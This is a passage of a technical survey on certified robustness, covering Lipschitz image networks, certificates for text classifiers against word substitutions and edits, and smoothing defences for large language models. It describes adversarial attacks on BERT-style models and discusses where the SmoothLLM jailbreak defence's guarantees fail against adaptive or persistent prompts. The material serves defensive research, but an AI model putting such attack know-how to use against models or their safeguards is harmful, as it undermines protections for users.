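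The random seed affects the eleven papers' results less than this comparison suggests, because Le and Cao trained their networks with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The certified accuracy of such networks falls sharply over a narrow range of radii. In this experiment the average fell from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so if a different seed shifts the drop slightly, the result at 0.007 changes greatly. Certified training gives much steadier results. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained their networks with three seeds, the standard deviation was at most 0.5 points.

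If differences of up to half a point count as ties, AD-CERT and CC-Dist tie in certified accuracy on all three benchmarks for which both have published figures, and AD-CERT and IBP tie on MNIST at 0.3. SortNet's lead at 8/255 and MTL-IBP's lead on TinyImageNet are both larger than half a point.

### More training images

Lipschitz networks improve substantially when trained with extra images generated by a diffusion model. Hu and colleagues trained the same 256-million-parameter LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 with and without such images. The extra images raised clean accuracy from 85.0% to 88.2% and increased certified accuracy at every ℓ2 radius they tested.

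| ℓ2 radius | Original images only | With generated images |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 73.2% | 79.2% |
| 72/255 | 58.8% | 68.0% |
| 108/255 | 43.3% | 54.9% |

The choice of layer matters less when the training data include generated images. Eight architectures trained this way, including this LipNeXt, all reached certified accuracies between 76.4% and 79.2% at 36/255. A comparison of Lipschitz networks is therefore fair only if all of them had the extra images or none did.

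On ImageNet, adding generated images to the training data raised the certified accuracy of BRONet, a network built from BRO layers, from 37.6% to 40.7% at 36/255. LipNeXt reached 41.2% without generated images, but it has two billion parameters, compared with BRONet's 86 million. AD-CERT and the retuned networks were trained only on the original images, so generated images may improve the ℓ∞ results too.

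### Is the lost accuracy unavoidable?

Mao and colleagues' results can be used to separate the clean accuracy lost by making a network robust from the clean accuracy lost by making that robustness provable. The table gives clean accuracy for the same seven-layer network under three kinds of training. EDAC is a recent form of adversarial training.

| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
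|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.50% | 91.27% | 91.27% | 47.96% |
| Adversarial (EDAC) | 99.58% | 89.18% | 78.95% | 46.79% |
| Certified (MTL-IBP) | 99.18% | 78.82% | 54.28% | 35.97% |

On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 12 points, and certified training lowers it by another 25. At the smaller radii on photographs, nearly all the loss occurs in moving from adversarial to certified training.

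Mangal and colleagues' view that well-separated classes make this loss avoidable in principle is easiest to see with two classes. Let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of all real images in each class, and suppose that every image in $A$ is at least $2r$ away from every image in $B$. Write $d(x,A)$ for the distance from $x$ to the nearest image in $A$, and classify by the sign of

$$h(x)=\tfrac12\bigl(d(x,B)-d(x,A)\bigr).$$

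Moving $x$ by some amount changes each distance by at most that amount, so $h$ has Lipschitz constant at most 1. On an image in $A$, the second distance is zero and the first is at least $2r$, so $h$ is at least $r$. Likewise, on an image in $B$, $h$ is at most $-r$. This classifier labels every real image correctly, and its score certifies each label against all changes smaller than $r$.

However, nobody has the full sets $A$ and $B$. With only the training images, the formula becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier. This classifier certifies every training image that is far enough from the other class, but it classifies new photographs poorly.

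Results at larger radii give little sign that current methods are approaching a classifier that is both accurate and certifiable. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP certified 34.97% of images in 2021 and AD-CERT certified 35.84% in 2026. The methods also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues examined six certified networks on MNIST at 0.3 and found that none could certify 452 of the 10,000 test images. The expected number would have been zero if the networks had failed independently. Some images seem to be hard for every method of this kind, though all six networks shared an architecture and relied on interval bounds in training.

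SortNet reached 40.39%, so the plateau near 35% is specific to interval-trained ReLU networks rather than inherent in the task. LipNeXt's 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is higher than the 91.27% of the ordinarily trained seven-layer network, although LipNeXt is far larger and had extra training images. A network can therefore be certifiable at a small ℓ2 radius with little loss of clean accuracy if the network and its training set are big enough. No method has yet come close to that at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

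## Can a text classifier be certified against word substitutions?

An attacker can change a pixel's brightness by a small amount, but words have no equivalent small change. A neural text classifier first turns each word into a word vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers, with similarly used words close together. The gradient gives a direction in this space, but a small step in that direction almost never ends on the vector of a real word, so the attacker has to pick replacements from a finite list.

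Even short lists of substitutes produce many combinations. If ten words have eight alternatives each, the sentence has $9^{10}$ versions, or about 3.5 billion. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) studied film reviews from IMDB, a standard data set for classifying reviews as positive or negative. The median review had $10^{31}$ versions, and the review with the most had $10^{271}$.

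Testing a random sample of these versions gives little information about the worst one. In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) attacked BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, on IMDB reviews and succeeded on more than 89.7% of them, changing 4.5 words on average. Yet for over 90% of reviews, BERT withstood random substitutions more than nine times out of ten.

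### From word lists to boxes

Jia and colleagues certify all the versions together with interval bound propagation. For each position in the text, they take the vectors of the original word and its permitted substitutes, and record the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. These values define a box containing all the vectors, which they propagate through the network using the usual interval rules.

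Suppose a word has the vector (1.0, 0.2) and its two substitutes have (1.4, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.5). The box runs from 0.8 to 1.4 in the first coordinate and from 0.2 to 0.6 in the second. If the network's score is $x_1-x_2$, its minimum over the box is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The three words score 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, so the true minimum is 0.3. The box's minimum is lower because it occurs at the corner (0.8, 0.6), which isn't the vector of any of the three words.

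With 300 coordinates, such a box is mostly empty space. Jia and colleagues reduce this empty space by passing every pretrained word vector through a trainable linear layer and a ReLU before they draw the box. If that layer computed $x_1-x_2$ in the example, the three words would become 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, and the interval from 0.3 to 0.8 would be exact. Drawing the box before applying the layer would give a wider interval, from 0.2 to 1.2. When Jia and colleagues left the layer out or drew the box before it, they could not train a convolutional network to more than 52.2% certified accuracy, on a task where guessing gives about 50%.

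### Intervals through gates and attention

The interval rules used for images cover linear layers and activations such as ReLU. Many text networks also multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text word by word and multiplies its running memory by "gates" that control how much to keep. Attention compares words through dot products and turns the results into weights with a softmax.

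For a product of two numbers in the intervals $[l_1,u_1]$ and $[l_2,u_2]$, the extremes always occur at the ends of the intervals:

$$C=\{l_1l_2,\;l_1u_2,\;u_1l_2,\;u_1u_2\},\qquad \min C\le z_1z_2\le\max C.$$

A gate between 0.2 and 0.6 times a memory value between −1 and 2 therefore lies between −0.6 and 1.2. A dot product is a sum of such products, so its bounds are the sums of theirs. A softmax weight is largest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible:

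$$\overline p_c=\frac{e^{u_c}}{e^{u_c}+\sum_{j\ne c}e^{l_j}}.$$

Swapping the upper and lower limits gives the smallest weight. If two words each have a score between 0 and 1, each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Each range is exact on its own, but the box formed from them allows both weights to be 0.73 at once, even though real weights add up to 1.

As with images, training mixes the clean loss with the interval loss and gradually widens the boxes. Using full-size boxes from the start lowered the certified accuracy of Jia and colleagues' convolutional network by five points.

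### What interval training achieved

Jia and colleagues compared interval training with ordinary training and with data augmentation, which added four random versions of every training text. They attacked the networks with a genetic algorithm that repeatedly combines and alters promising versions of a text. In their second task, SNLI, the network judges whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the attacker may change only the second sentence.

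| Data set and network | Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| | Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| | Interval | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| IMDB, LSTM | Interval | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| SNLI, summed word vectors | Ordinary | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| | Data augmentation | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| | Interval | 75.0% | 72.7% |
| SNLI, attention | Data augmentation | 70.8% | 1.4% |
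| | Interval | 73.7% | 72.4% |

The true robust accuracy of the interval-trained convolutional network on the 1,000 test reviews lies between 74.2% and 75.0%. For the augmented attention network on SNLI, which was not trained with interval bounds, it lies between 1.4% and 70.8%.

Interval training lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network on IMDB and from 83% to 79% for the simpler network on SNLI. The interval-trained IMDB network reached only 86% even on its own training reviews, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

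### Allowing only a few changes

Jia and colleagues let the attacker replace every word that has a substitute. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) instead allows up to δ changes, either synonyms or single-letter typos. A box cannot represent this limit, because a box around all the sentences with one change also contains the sentence with every word changed.

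They use a simplex instead. For each possible single change, they multiply its effect on the sentence's vectors by δ and add the result to the original sentence. The original sentence and these new points are the corners of a region that contains every sentence with up to δ changes, because the sum of δ changes equals the average of the same changes after each is multiplied by δ. A linear layer's outputs reach their extremes at the corners, so checking the corners gives the first layer's intervals. Suppose changes at four positions can lower a neuron's input by at most 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Two changes can then lower it by at most 0.9. The simplex bound is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, and the box bound is 1.5.

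With so few changes, Huang and colleagues could also find the true robust accuracy by testing every version of a sentence, even though a sentence with three typos can have up to 1,436,026 versions. The table shows their results for typos in sentences from film reviews. The attack, HotFlip, uses gradients to estimate which replacement will do the most harm. Adversarial training used the same attack.

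| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Interval | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Adversarial training leaves the network vulnerable on about two thirds of the sentences it seemed to protect, although it scores slightly better than interval training when judged by the attack alone. One typo, "sern" for "seen" in "you've seen them a million times", changed the prediction from negative to positive. For synonyms, where a sentence had at most 5,136 versions, the two methods were much closer, with true robust accuracies of 74.6% and 76.5%. Training on bounds has a larger advantage when there are more versions of a sentence that an attack can miss.

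Testing every combination of substitutions soon becomes too slow as texts get longer. A 200-word review with eight alternatives per word has about 670 million versions with exactly three words changed.

### Linear bounds for transformers

Intervals loosen with every layer, and transformers such as BERT use attention in all of theirs. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built the first verifier for them by extending linear relaxations of the CROWN type to attention. They enclose a product between two planes:

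$$l_yx+l_xy-l_xl_y\;\le\;xy\;\le\;u_yx+l_xy-l_xu_y.$$

The left side follows from $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)\ge0$ and the right side from $(x-l_x)(u_y-y)\ge0$. Because these bounds remain functions of $x$ and $y$, later layers can cancel terms that come from the same word, which is impossible with intervals. The resulting bounds were significantly tighter than interval bounds.

Later work on verification has focused on the softmax. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) describes a verifier that uses the fact that the weights add up to 1. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derives tighter linear bounds and tests them on a sentiment transformer. Precision was still a research problem in May 2026, when *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) proposed another refinement for BERT-style models.

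Shi and colleagues certify a ball around the vectors of chosen words, so the certificate covers a synonym only if its vector lies inside the ball. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) computes the radii of similar balls for convolutional networks and LSTMs, and points out that the ball also contains points that correspond to no meaningful text. Still, for some IMDB reviews, it proves that replacing a single word with any other word would not change the prediction.

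### Random synonyms

Randomized smoothing does not require bounding attention, because it needs only the labels a classifier gives to altered copies of a text. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) introduced such a method, which replaces each word at random with one from a set of up to 100 related words, possibly the word itself, and takes a vote over the classifier's labels for many copies.

If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the random copies draw on the synonym's set instead of the original word's. Let $q_i$ be the smallest share of the set at position $i$ that any permitted synonym's set has in common with it. When the attacker may change every word, no class's share of the vote can move by more than

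$$D=1-\prod_i q_i.$$

The prediction is certified if the winning class leads the runner-up by more than $2D$. If two words in a sentence have overlaps of 0.95 and 0.9 and all the others have overlaps of 1, then $D$ is 0.145 and the lead must exceed 29 percentage points. Overlaps of 1 are possible because Ye and colleagues build the sets by following chains of synonyms. If a chain leads to fewer than 100 words, they all share one set, and swapping one for another doesn't help an attacker.

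On IMDB, SAFER certified 81.16% of reviews with a convolutional network and 87.35% with BERT. Ye and colleagues report 79.74% for Jia and colleagues' method with the same synonym lists. On Amazon reviews, a harder task, SAFER certified 24.92% and Jia and colleagues' method 14.00%. Accuracy suffers if the random sets are too small or too large. With 20 words per set, the convolutional network had 88.47% clean accuracy but only 65.58% certified accuracy, because the sets overlapped too little. With 1,000 words, random replacement damaged the text so much that clean accuracy fell to 67.54%.

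### Random masks

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) drop the synonym list altogether in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*. Their method, RanMASK, hides a fixed share of the words at random and takes a vote over many masked copies. If the attacker changes only a few words, most copies may show none of them. For a text of $h$ words with $k$ left visible and $d$ changed, the probability that a copy shows at least one changed word is

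$$\Delta=1-\binom{h-d}{k}\Big/\binom{h}{k}.$$

Only these copies can change their votes, so the correct class is sure to keep its majority if its vote share $p$ satisfies $p-\Delta>0.5$. For a 40-word text with four words visible in each copy and five words changed, $\Delta$ is 0.427, so $p$ must exceed 0.927.

Zeng and colleagues relax this condition to $p-\beta\Delta>0.5$, where β is the share of correct votes among copies that show a changed word. Copies that were already wrong cannot reduce the number of correct votes, so the relaxed condition is valid if β refers to the words the attacker changes. But Zeng and colleagues estimate β by averaging over random positions, find it close to $p$, and use $p$ instead. An attacker would choose the most informative words, for which β can be higher.

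A small example shows how this can produce a false certificate. Take a ten-word text whose copies each show three words, so that Δ is 0.3 for one change. Suppose 75% of the copies get the correct label, including all those that show one key word. The relaxed formula gives 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.525 and certifies the text. But replacing the key word could flip every copy that shows it, leaving the correct label with only 45% of the votes. The error can be smaller for longer texts. For example, a 40-word text that only just qualifies for five changes under the relaxed rule would still qualify for four under the safe one.

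With the relaxed rule, Zeng and colleagues certified at least half of the news items in AG News, a four-topic data set, against any change to five words. To do this, they had to hide 90% of the words, and clean accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 96.2% when they hid 40%. For sentences from film reviews, they certified at least half against changes to two words, and clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 83.3%. Sentiment often depends on one or two words, and the network could not learn the task when 90% of the words were hidden.

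*RobustMask* (2025) extends random masking to systems that rank documents, and *CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing with word substitutions to large language models.

### Higher scores without proofs

*Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) trains classifiers against attacks inside the convex hull of each word's synonyms, the smallest convex region that contains their vectors. In the example with three word vectors, the minimum of $x_1-x_2$ over the hull is exactly 0.3. The attack searches over mixtures of the synonyms' vectors, and a penalty pushes each mixture towards a single real word. Under the genetic attack on IMDB, the method's accuracy was 78.2% with a convolutional network and 79.0% with an LSTM, compared with 75.0% and 64.7% for interval training. But the method gives no certificate, whereas interval training guarantees that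 the convolutional network is at least 74.2% accurate under any permitted substitutions on the reviews that Jia and colleagues tested.

Accuracy under attack can also depend on which outputs the attacker sees. Zeng and colleagues attacked SAFER on AG News with TextFooler, which changes one word at a time and checks how the classifier's scores respond. SAFER kept 78.6% accuracy when it returned vote shares, but only 26.1% when it returned average scores. Vote shares barely change until the label is about to flip, so they give the attack no useful guidance, much as useless gradients hid the weakness of earlier image defences. RanMASK with only 5% of the words hidden kept 68.6% accuracy in the same test, although it could certify almost no changes.

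Some papers use the word "certified" for results of this kind. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, train networks to have small first and second derivatives, extending *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), which bounded only the first. They prove an inequality that could certify predictions, but their experiments measure accuracy under three attacks, and only on texts that the network already classifies correctly. On a question-topic data set where clean accuracy is 63.3%, they report a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7%, which is a share of the correctly classified questions. That is about 57% of all the questions, and it is an upper limit on robust accuracy, not the lower limit that a certificate would give.

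### Who decides what counts as a synonym?

A certificate based on a list of allowed substitutions applies only to that list, and papers build their lists differently. Jia and colleagues use a word's eight nearest neighbours in a vector space adjusted to keep antonyms apart. Huang and colleagues use a database of paraphrases, and Ye and colleagues use all words above a similarity threshold. Their certified accuracies are therefore comparable only if someone reruns the methods on the same lists.

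Attackers can use substitutions outside these lists. Zeng and colleagues note that TextFooler considers up to 50 neighbours per word, and that another attack generates replacements with BERT as it runs, so no defender can know them in advance. They call the assumption of a known list unrealistic, and Bouri and colleagues largely agree. Dong and colleagues measured 69.5% accuracy for the interval-trained convolutional network on IMDB under an attack called PWWS, below the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues had certified. Unless the trained networks or test reviews differed, PWWS must have used substitutions outside the certified sets.

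The lists also include replacements that a careful reader would reject. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a film that "fails loudly" became one that "fails aloud". La Malfa and colleagues made the classifier label a technology story as world news by replacing "U.S." with "China". Small shifts in meaning add up across a text and along chains of synonyms. Jia and colleagues considered giving all neighbouring words the same vector, which would have made the classifier robust automatically, but this would have merged 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Jia and colleagues therefore compare each replacement with the original word, allow one replacement per position, and at test time exclude replacements to which a language model gives too low a probability. People had judged that similar substitutions kept the original label, but they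 checked only a sample of attacks, and the $10^{31}$ versions of a review are too many for people to read.

RanMASK has the opposite problem, because its certificate covers every possible change to a few words. Changing five words in a 40-word news item will rarely alter its correct topic. But changing "love" to "hate" in a one-sentence film review should alter the prediction, so a certificate that it won't guarantees a wrong answer.

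## Do guarantees for text extend to insertions, deletions and large language models?

Certificates against word substitutions compare two texts position by position, so they cover an attacker who replaces a word but not one who adds a word at the start. If "the food was cold" becomes "honestly the food was cold", every original word shifts by one place and the two texts differ at every position. Interval bounds have the same weakness, because each set of bounds applies to one position and the number of positions is fixed.

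### Counting edits

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. The two sentences above are one edit apart. "Food was really cold" is two edits from "the food was cold" because it drops "the" and adds "really", although the two sentences differ at three of their four positions.

An edit can apply to a word, a character or a byte. One character-level edit changes at most two words, since adding or removing a space can split a word or join two. A certificate against any two word-level edits therefore covers any one character-level edit.

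### Deleting words at random

Randomized smoothing can certify robustness within an edit distance if the noise consists of deletions. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) deletes each element of a sequence independently with probability $p$, classifies many shortened copies and takes a vote among the predictions. The guarantee also covers insertions and substitutions, even though the noise only deletes, because smoothing only requires similar inputs to produce similar collections of noisy copies.

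A short argument gives the certificate. Suppose an attacker turns text $x$ into $x'$ with $r$ edits. Pair every unchanged word with itself in the other text, and every replaced word with its replacement. Inserted and deleted words have no partner. Now toss one coin per pair or unpaired word, and delete whatever the coin selects from both texts. Each text still loses its words independently with probability $p$. If the coins delete all the words involved in the $r$ edits, the two shortened texts are identical and get the same label. This happens with probability $p^r$, so for every class $c$

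$$|P_x(c)-P_{x'}(c)|\le 1-p^r.$$

With two classes, the prediction holds after $r$ edits if the winning vote share $\mu$ satisfies $\mu-(1-p^r)>0.5$. For $p=0.9$ and $\mu=0.95$, the winning class keeps at least 54% of the vote after five edits but is guaranteed only 48% after six, so the certified radius is five edits.

Huang and colleagues derive the same bound with a longer proof. They take the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, and match the shortened copies that either text could produce from it. Their proof also gives larger radii against more limited attackers. In the example, an attacker who can only insert words needs more than six insertions to change the prediction, and one who can only delete words needs more than 21 deletions. Their table counts edits from the altered text back to the original, so its row for insertions applies to an attacker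 who deletes. The general bound may be loose, because the usual proof technique for smoothing, which finds the worst possible classifier exactly, was intractable here.

The deletion rate also limits the certified radius. Even a unanimous vote certifies at most three edits at a rate of 80%, six at 90% and 13 at 95%. The method therefore works best when a classifier can recognise the class from a small fraction of the input. RS-Del tested the method on malware detectors.

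### Results on text

For natural language, *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended the certificate to use the runner-up's vote share. At deletion rate $p$, an attack of $r$ edits can lower the winner's share and raise the runner-up's by up to $1-p^r$ each, so the winner's lead must exceed $2(1-p^r)$. If the winner has 65% of the vote and the runner-up 10%, this certifies three edits at a deletion rate of 90%. Using the winner's share alone would certify only one.

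They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model similar to BERT, on texts with words deleted at the rate used for smoothing. The table compares the resulting model with RanMASK, the random masking method, whose guarantees cover only substitutions. LUN and SatNews are data sets for detecting unreliable news. Each cell for a smoothed model gives clean accuracy, then the median certified radius in words.

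| Data set | Deletion or masking rate | Ordinary RoBERTa | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 80% | 94.84% | 93.91% / 2 | 93.33% / 2 |
| IMDB | 90% | 93.47% | 86.87% / 2 | 88.26% / 2 |
| SpamAssassin | 90% | 98.02% | 97.65% / 6 | 97.81% / 6 |
| LUN | 90% | 99.16% | 97.91% / 6 | 98.28% / 6 |
| SatNews | 95% | 94.22% | 90.10% / 7 | 92.07% / 8 |

At the same radius, CERT-ED gives a stronger guarantee because its certificate also covers insertions and deletions. Its median certified radius is six on SpamAssassin and LUN, the largest possible with a 90% deletion rate. The median is only two on IMDB, even though its reviews are about as long as the SpamAssassin emails, probably because sentiment can depend on a single word.

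The statistical confidence is lower than is usual for images. Huang and colleagues use 4,000 shortened copies and a 95% confidence level, so each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being false. Cohen and colleagues allow a 0.1% chance for Gaussian smoothing.

CERT-ED also kept higher accuracy than RanMASK under every attack that only substituted words or altered characters. Results were mixed for attacks that can insert words. Under one such attack on AG News, CERT-ED kept 67.9% accuracy and RanMASK kept 77.3%. CERT-ED processes texts about three times as fast as RanMASK, so the attack made twice as many queries against it within the ten-minute limit. On SatNews, the same attack ran out of time on every text for both methods. Timeouts counted as successful defences, so the high scores there are weak evidence of robustness.

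### Deleting more from longer texts

A fixed deletion rate suits only some lengths. At 90%, a 230-word review keeps 23 words on average, but a 30-word one keeps three. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate grow with the number of words $n$:

$$p(n)=\max\bigl(p_{\min},\;1-k/n\bigr).$$

On IMDB, with $p_{\min}=0.9$ and $k=23$, a 460-word review has a deletion rate of 95%, which leaves about 23 words and raises the cap on its radius well above six.

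The coin argument no longer works directly, because an inserted word changes the text's length and therefore the deletion rate for every word. Each shortened copy becomes more or less likely by a factor that depends on how many words it keeps. Huang and colleagues bound the loss of correct votes by assuming that those votes come from the copies whose probability falls most. Finding this worst case is a form of knapsack problem. The bound depends only on the lengths of the original text, the edited text and their longest common subsequence. The certifier can therefore check every mix of insertions, deletions and substitutions at radius one, then two, and so on until a check fails.

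A variant, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and uses training data to search for the best number of words to keep in each group. The table gives clean accuracy and the mean certified radius, which counts misclassified texts as zero. The Yelp task is to predict a review's rating, from one to five stars.

| Data set | CERT-ED, 90% | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 58.57% / 0.75 | 56.98% / 0.99 | 56.22% / 0.77 |
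| IMDB | 88.26% / 2.35 | 87.99% / 2.86 | 88.06% / 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 97.81% / 5.03 | 97.73% / 6.25 | 96.93% / 12.35 |
| LUN | 98.20% / 4.94 | 97.88% / 5.65 | 95.09% / 10.69 |

(The paper's main results table labels the IMDB rows "SpamAssassin" and the SpamAssassin rows "Yelp", but its other tables show which is which.)

AdaptDel raises the mean radius by between 14% and 32%, and AdaptDel+ more than doubles it on SpamAssassin and LUN. However, the comparison includes CERT-ED only at a 90% deletion rate, which caps its radius at six. With its minimum rate raised to 95%, plain AdaptDel reaches a mean radius of 11.58 on SpamAssassin, almost as large as AdaptDel+'s, at 97.69% clean accuracy. A fixed rate of 95% would allow a radius of up to 13 edits, so much of the gain may come from deleting more text rather than from adapting the rate.

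### A Lipschitz constant for edits

Smoothing needs thousands of classifications per text and gives a probabilistic certificate. *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) instead trains convolutional networks whose margin has a limited Lipschitz constant in edit distance. The method, LipsLev, reads a text character by character and gives a deterministic certificate in one forward pass. If one edit can change the margin by at most $G$, a text with margin $m$ is certified against $\lfloor m/G\rfloor$ edits.

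To bound $G$ layer by layer, they need a distance between sequences of vectors, because the hidden layers no longer contain characters. They use one in which inserting or deleting a vector costs its length, and replacing it costs the distance between the old vector and the new one. Each layer then has its own constant:

- For the layer that turns characters into vectors, the constant is the length of the longest vector or the largest distance between two vectors, whichever is greater.
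- A convolution that reads $q$ characters at a time uses $q$ weight matrices $K_1,\dots,K_q$. Each character passes through every one of them as the window slides along, so the constant is $\lVert K_1\rVert+\dots+\lVert K_q\rVert$.
- The network adds up the results over all positions and applies a final linear layer. Its constant for two classes is the norm of the difference between their weight vectors.

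$G$ is at most the product of these constants. During training, the network divides each layer's output by that layer's constant, which keeps $G$ at 1 or below, so a margin of 2.3 certifies two edits.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also measured the true robust accuracy at one edit by testing every version of each text that one edit could produce. An AG News text had up to 85,686 such versions. The table gives results for the network on which LipsLev certified the most texts at one edit. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews. The Fake-News figures come from only 50 texts.

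| Data set | Clean accuracy | True robust accuracy, 1 edit | Interval bounds, 1 edit | LipsLev, 1 edit | LipsLev, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80% | 62.07% | 29.10% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 | 69.69% | 45.22% | 19.00% | 18.69% | 1.83% |
| IMDB | 74.57% | 67.43% | 61.50% | 31.37% | 5.90% |
| Fake-News | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 91.33% | 75.33% |

On AG News, LipsLev certifies fewer than two thirds of the texts that are robust to one edit. On IMDB, the interval method certifies almost twice as many texts as LipsLev, but it has little practical use because it takes longer than testing every edited version of a text.

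LipsLev's advantage is speed. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe it as four orders of magnitude faster than existing methods. For the AG News network in the table, LipsLev took about 10 milliseconds per text, while the interval method took 32 seconds, making LipsLev about 3,000 times faster. Across all their networks, it was about 1,100 to 165,000 times faster.

The constraint lowers accuracy considerably. On SST-2, ordinary training gave 86% to 89% clean accuracy and certified nothing, while the constrained networks reached 63% to 67%. CERT-ED does much better on AG News, with 93.33% clean accuracy and a median radius of two word edits, which covers any single character edit on at least half the texts. However, its guarantees hold only with 95% confidence and require far more computation.

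Extending LipsLev to transformers would be difficult because attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Most transformers also group characters into tokens, so one edited character can change several tokens.

### Certificates around an untouched model

CERT-ED, AdaptDel and LipsLev all train the classifier to suit its certificate. The methods for large language models described below provide certificates without changing the model. They alter its input many times and combine the answers, which works even through a commercial interface. They succeed only if the model already handles altered inputs well.

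*CluCERT* applies this approach to ChatGPT-3.5. A language model first shortens the input to its most important words. The method then makes copies with random words replaced by synonyms, keeps the largest group of copies with similar meanings, and takes a vote. The paper reports average radii of 3.51 substituted words on AG News, 1.58 on SST-2 and 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. RanMASK, given the same shortened inputs, reached 2.78, 1.24 and 0.80.

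These radii are not sound certificates for the original text, for several reasons:

- The radius applies to the shortened input. Changing one word of the original may lead the language model to keep different words, and no bound covers that step.
- The proof assumes that a replaced word leaves no trace in the copy. But the method picks a synonym of that very word, so the attacker's choice of word can affect the copy even after the replacement.
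- The formula contains a factor for the worst case over all permitted changes. The implementation uses the winning class's vote share instead, which relies on an independence assumption, as RanMASK's relaxed rule does.

For GSM8K, even a valid certificate would sometimes guarantee a wrong answer, for example after "three" is replaced with "four".

SmoothLLM (Robey et al., 2023) defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce content it normally refuses. It randomly changes some characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the responses are harmful. Its original guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once at least $k$ characters of the adversarial text have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested this assumption in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two models with seven billion parameters each.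 The attacks' success rate fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed but did not drop to zero.

They therefore assume only that an attack fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ after $k$ or more changes, where $\varepsilon$ is a probability, not a radius. In their example, a 240-character prompt ends in 100 adversarial characters, and the defence changes 24 characters at random in each copy of the prompt. With $k=6$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, each copy defeats the attack with probability at least about 93%, and a majority of ten copies defeats it more than 99.9% of the time.

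This guarantee depends on how particular attacks behave, whereas the certificates for classifiers cover every input within some distance. Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate ε from measured success rates and assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence. The calculation is also valid only if ε holds for each prompt separately, but the success rates are averages over many prompts. If 5% of the adversarial prompts survived every change and the rest always failed, the average success rate would be 5%, but no number of votes would stop the prompts that survived.

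### Text and images together

Some models judge text and images jointly, and an attacker can alter both. Seferis and colleagues kept the text fixed when they computed certificates for such models. Certifying each input separately isn't enough, because an attacker could change the text to bring the vote close to the threshold, then cross it with a small change to the image, while keeping each change within its certified limit.

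Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, published in May 2026, derive a joint certificate. They replace text tokens at random and add Gaussian noise to the image. As with Gaussian smoothing, the worst classifier places its correct votes on the noisy samples that the attack makes rarest. Let $P(z)$ and $P'(z)$ be the probabilities of a noisy text $z$ before and after the attack, and let $\gamma(z)=P'(z)/P(z)$. For an image change of ℓ2 size ε, the method finds the cut-off $t$ that matches the measured vote share $p_A$:

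$$\sum_z P(z)\,\Phi\Bigl(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}+\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{t}{\gamma(z)}\Bigr)=p_A.$$

The smallest possible vote share after the attack is then

$$\sum_z P'(z)\,\Phi\Bigl(-\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}+\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{t}{\gamma(z)}\Bigr).$$

If the text doesn't change, every $\gamma(z)$ is 1 and the result is the usual Gaussian certificate.

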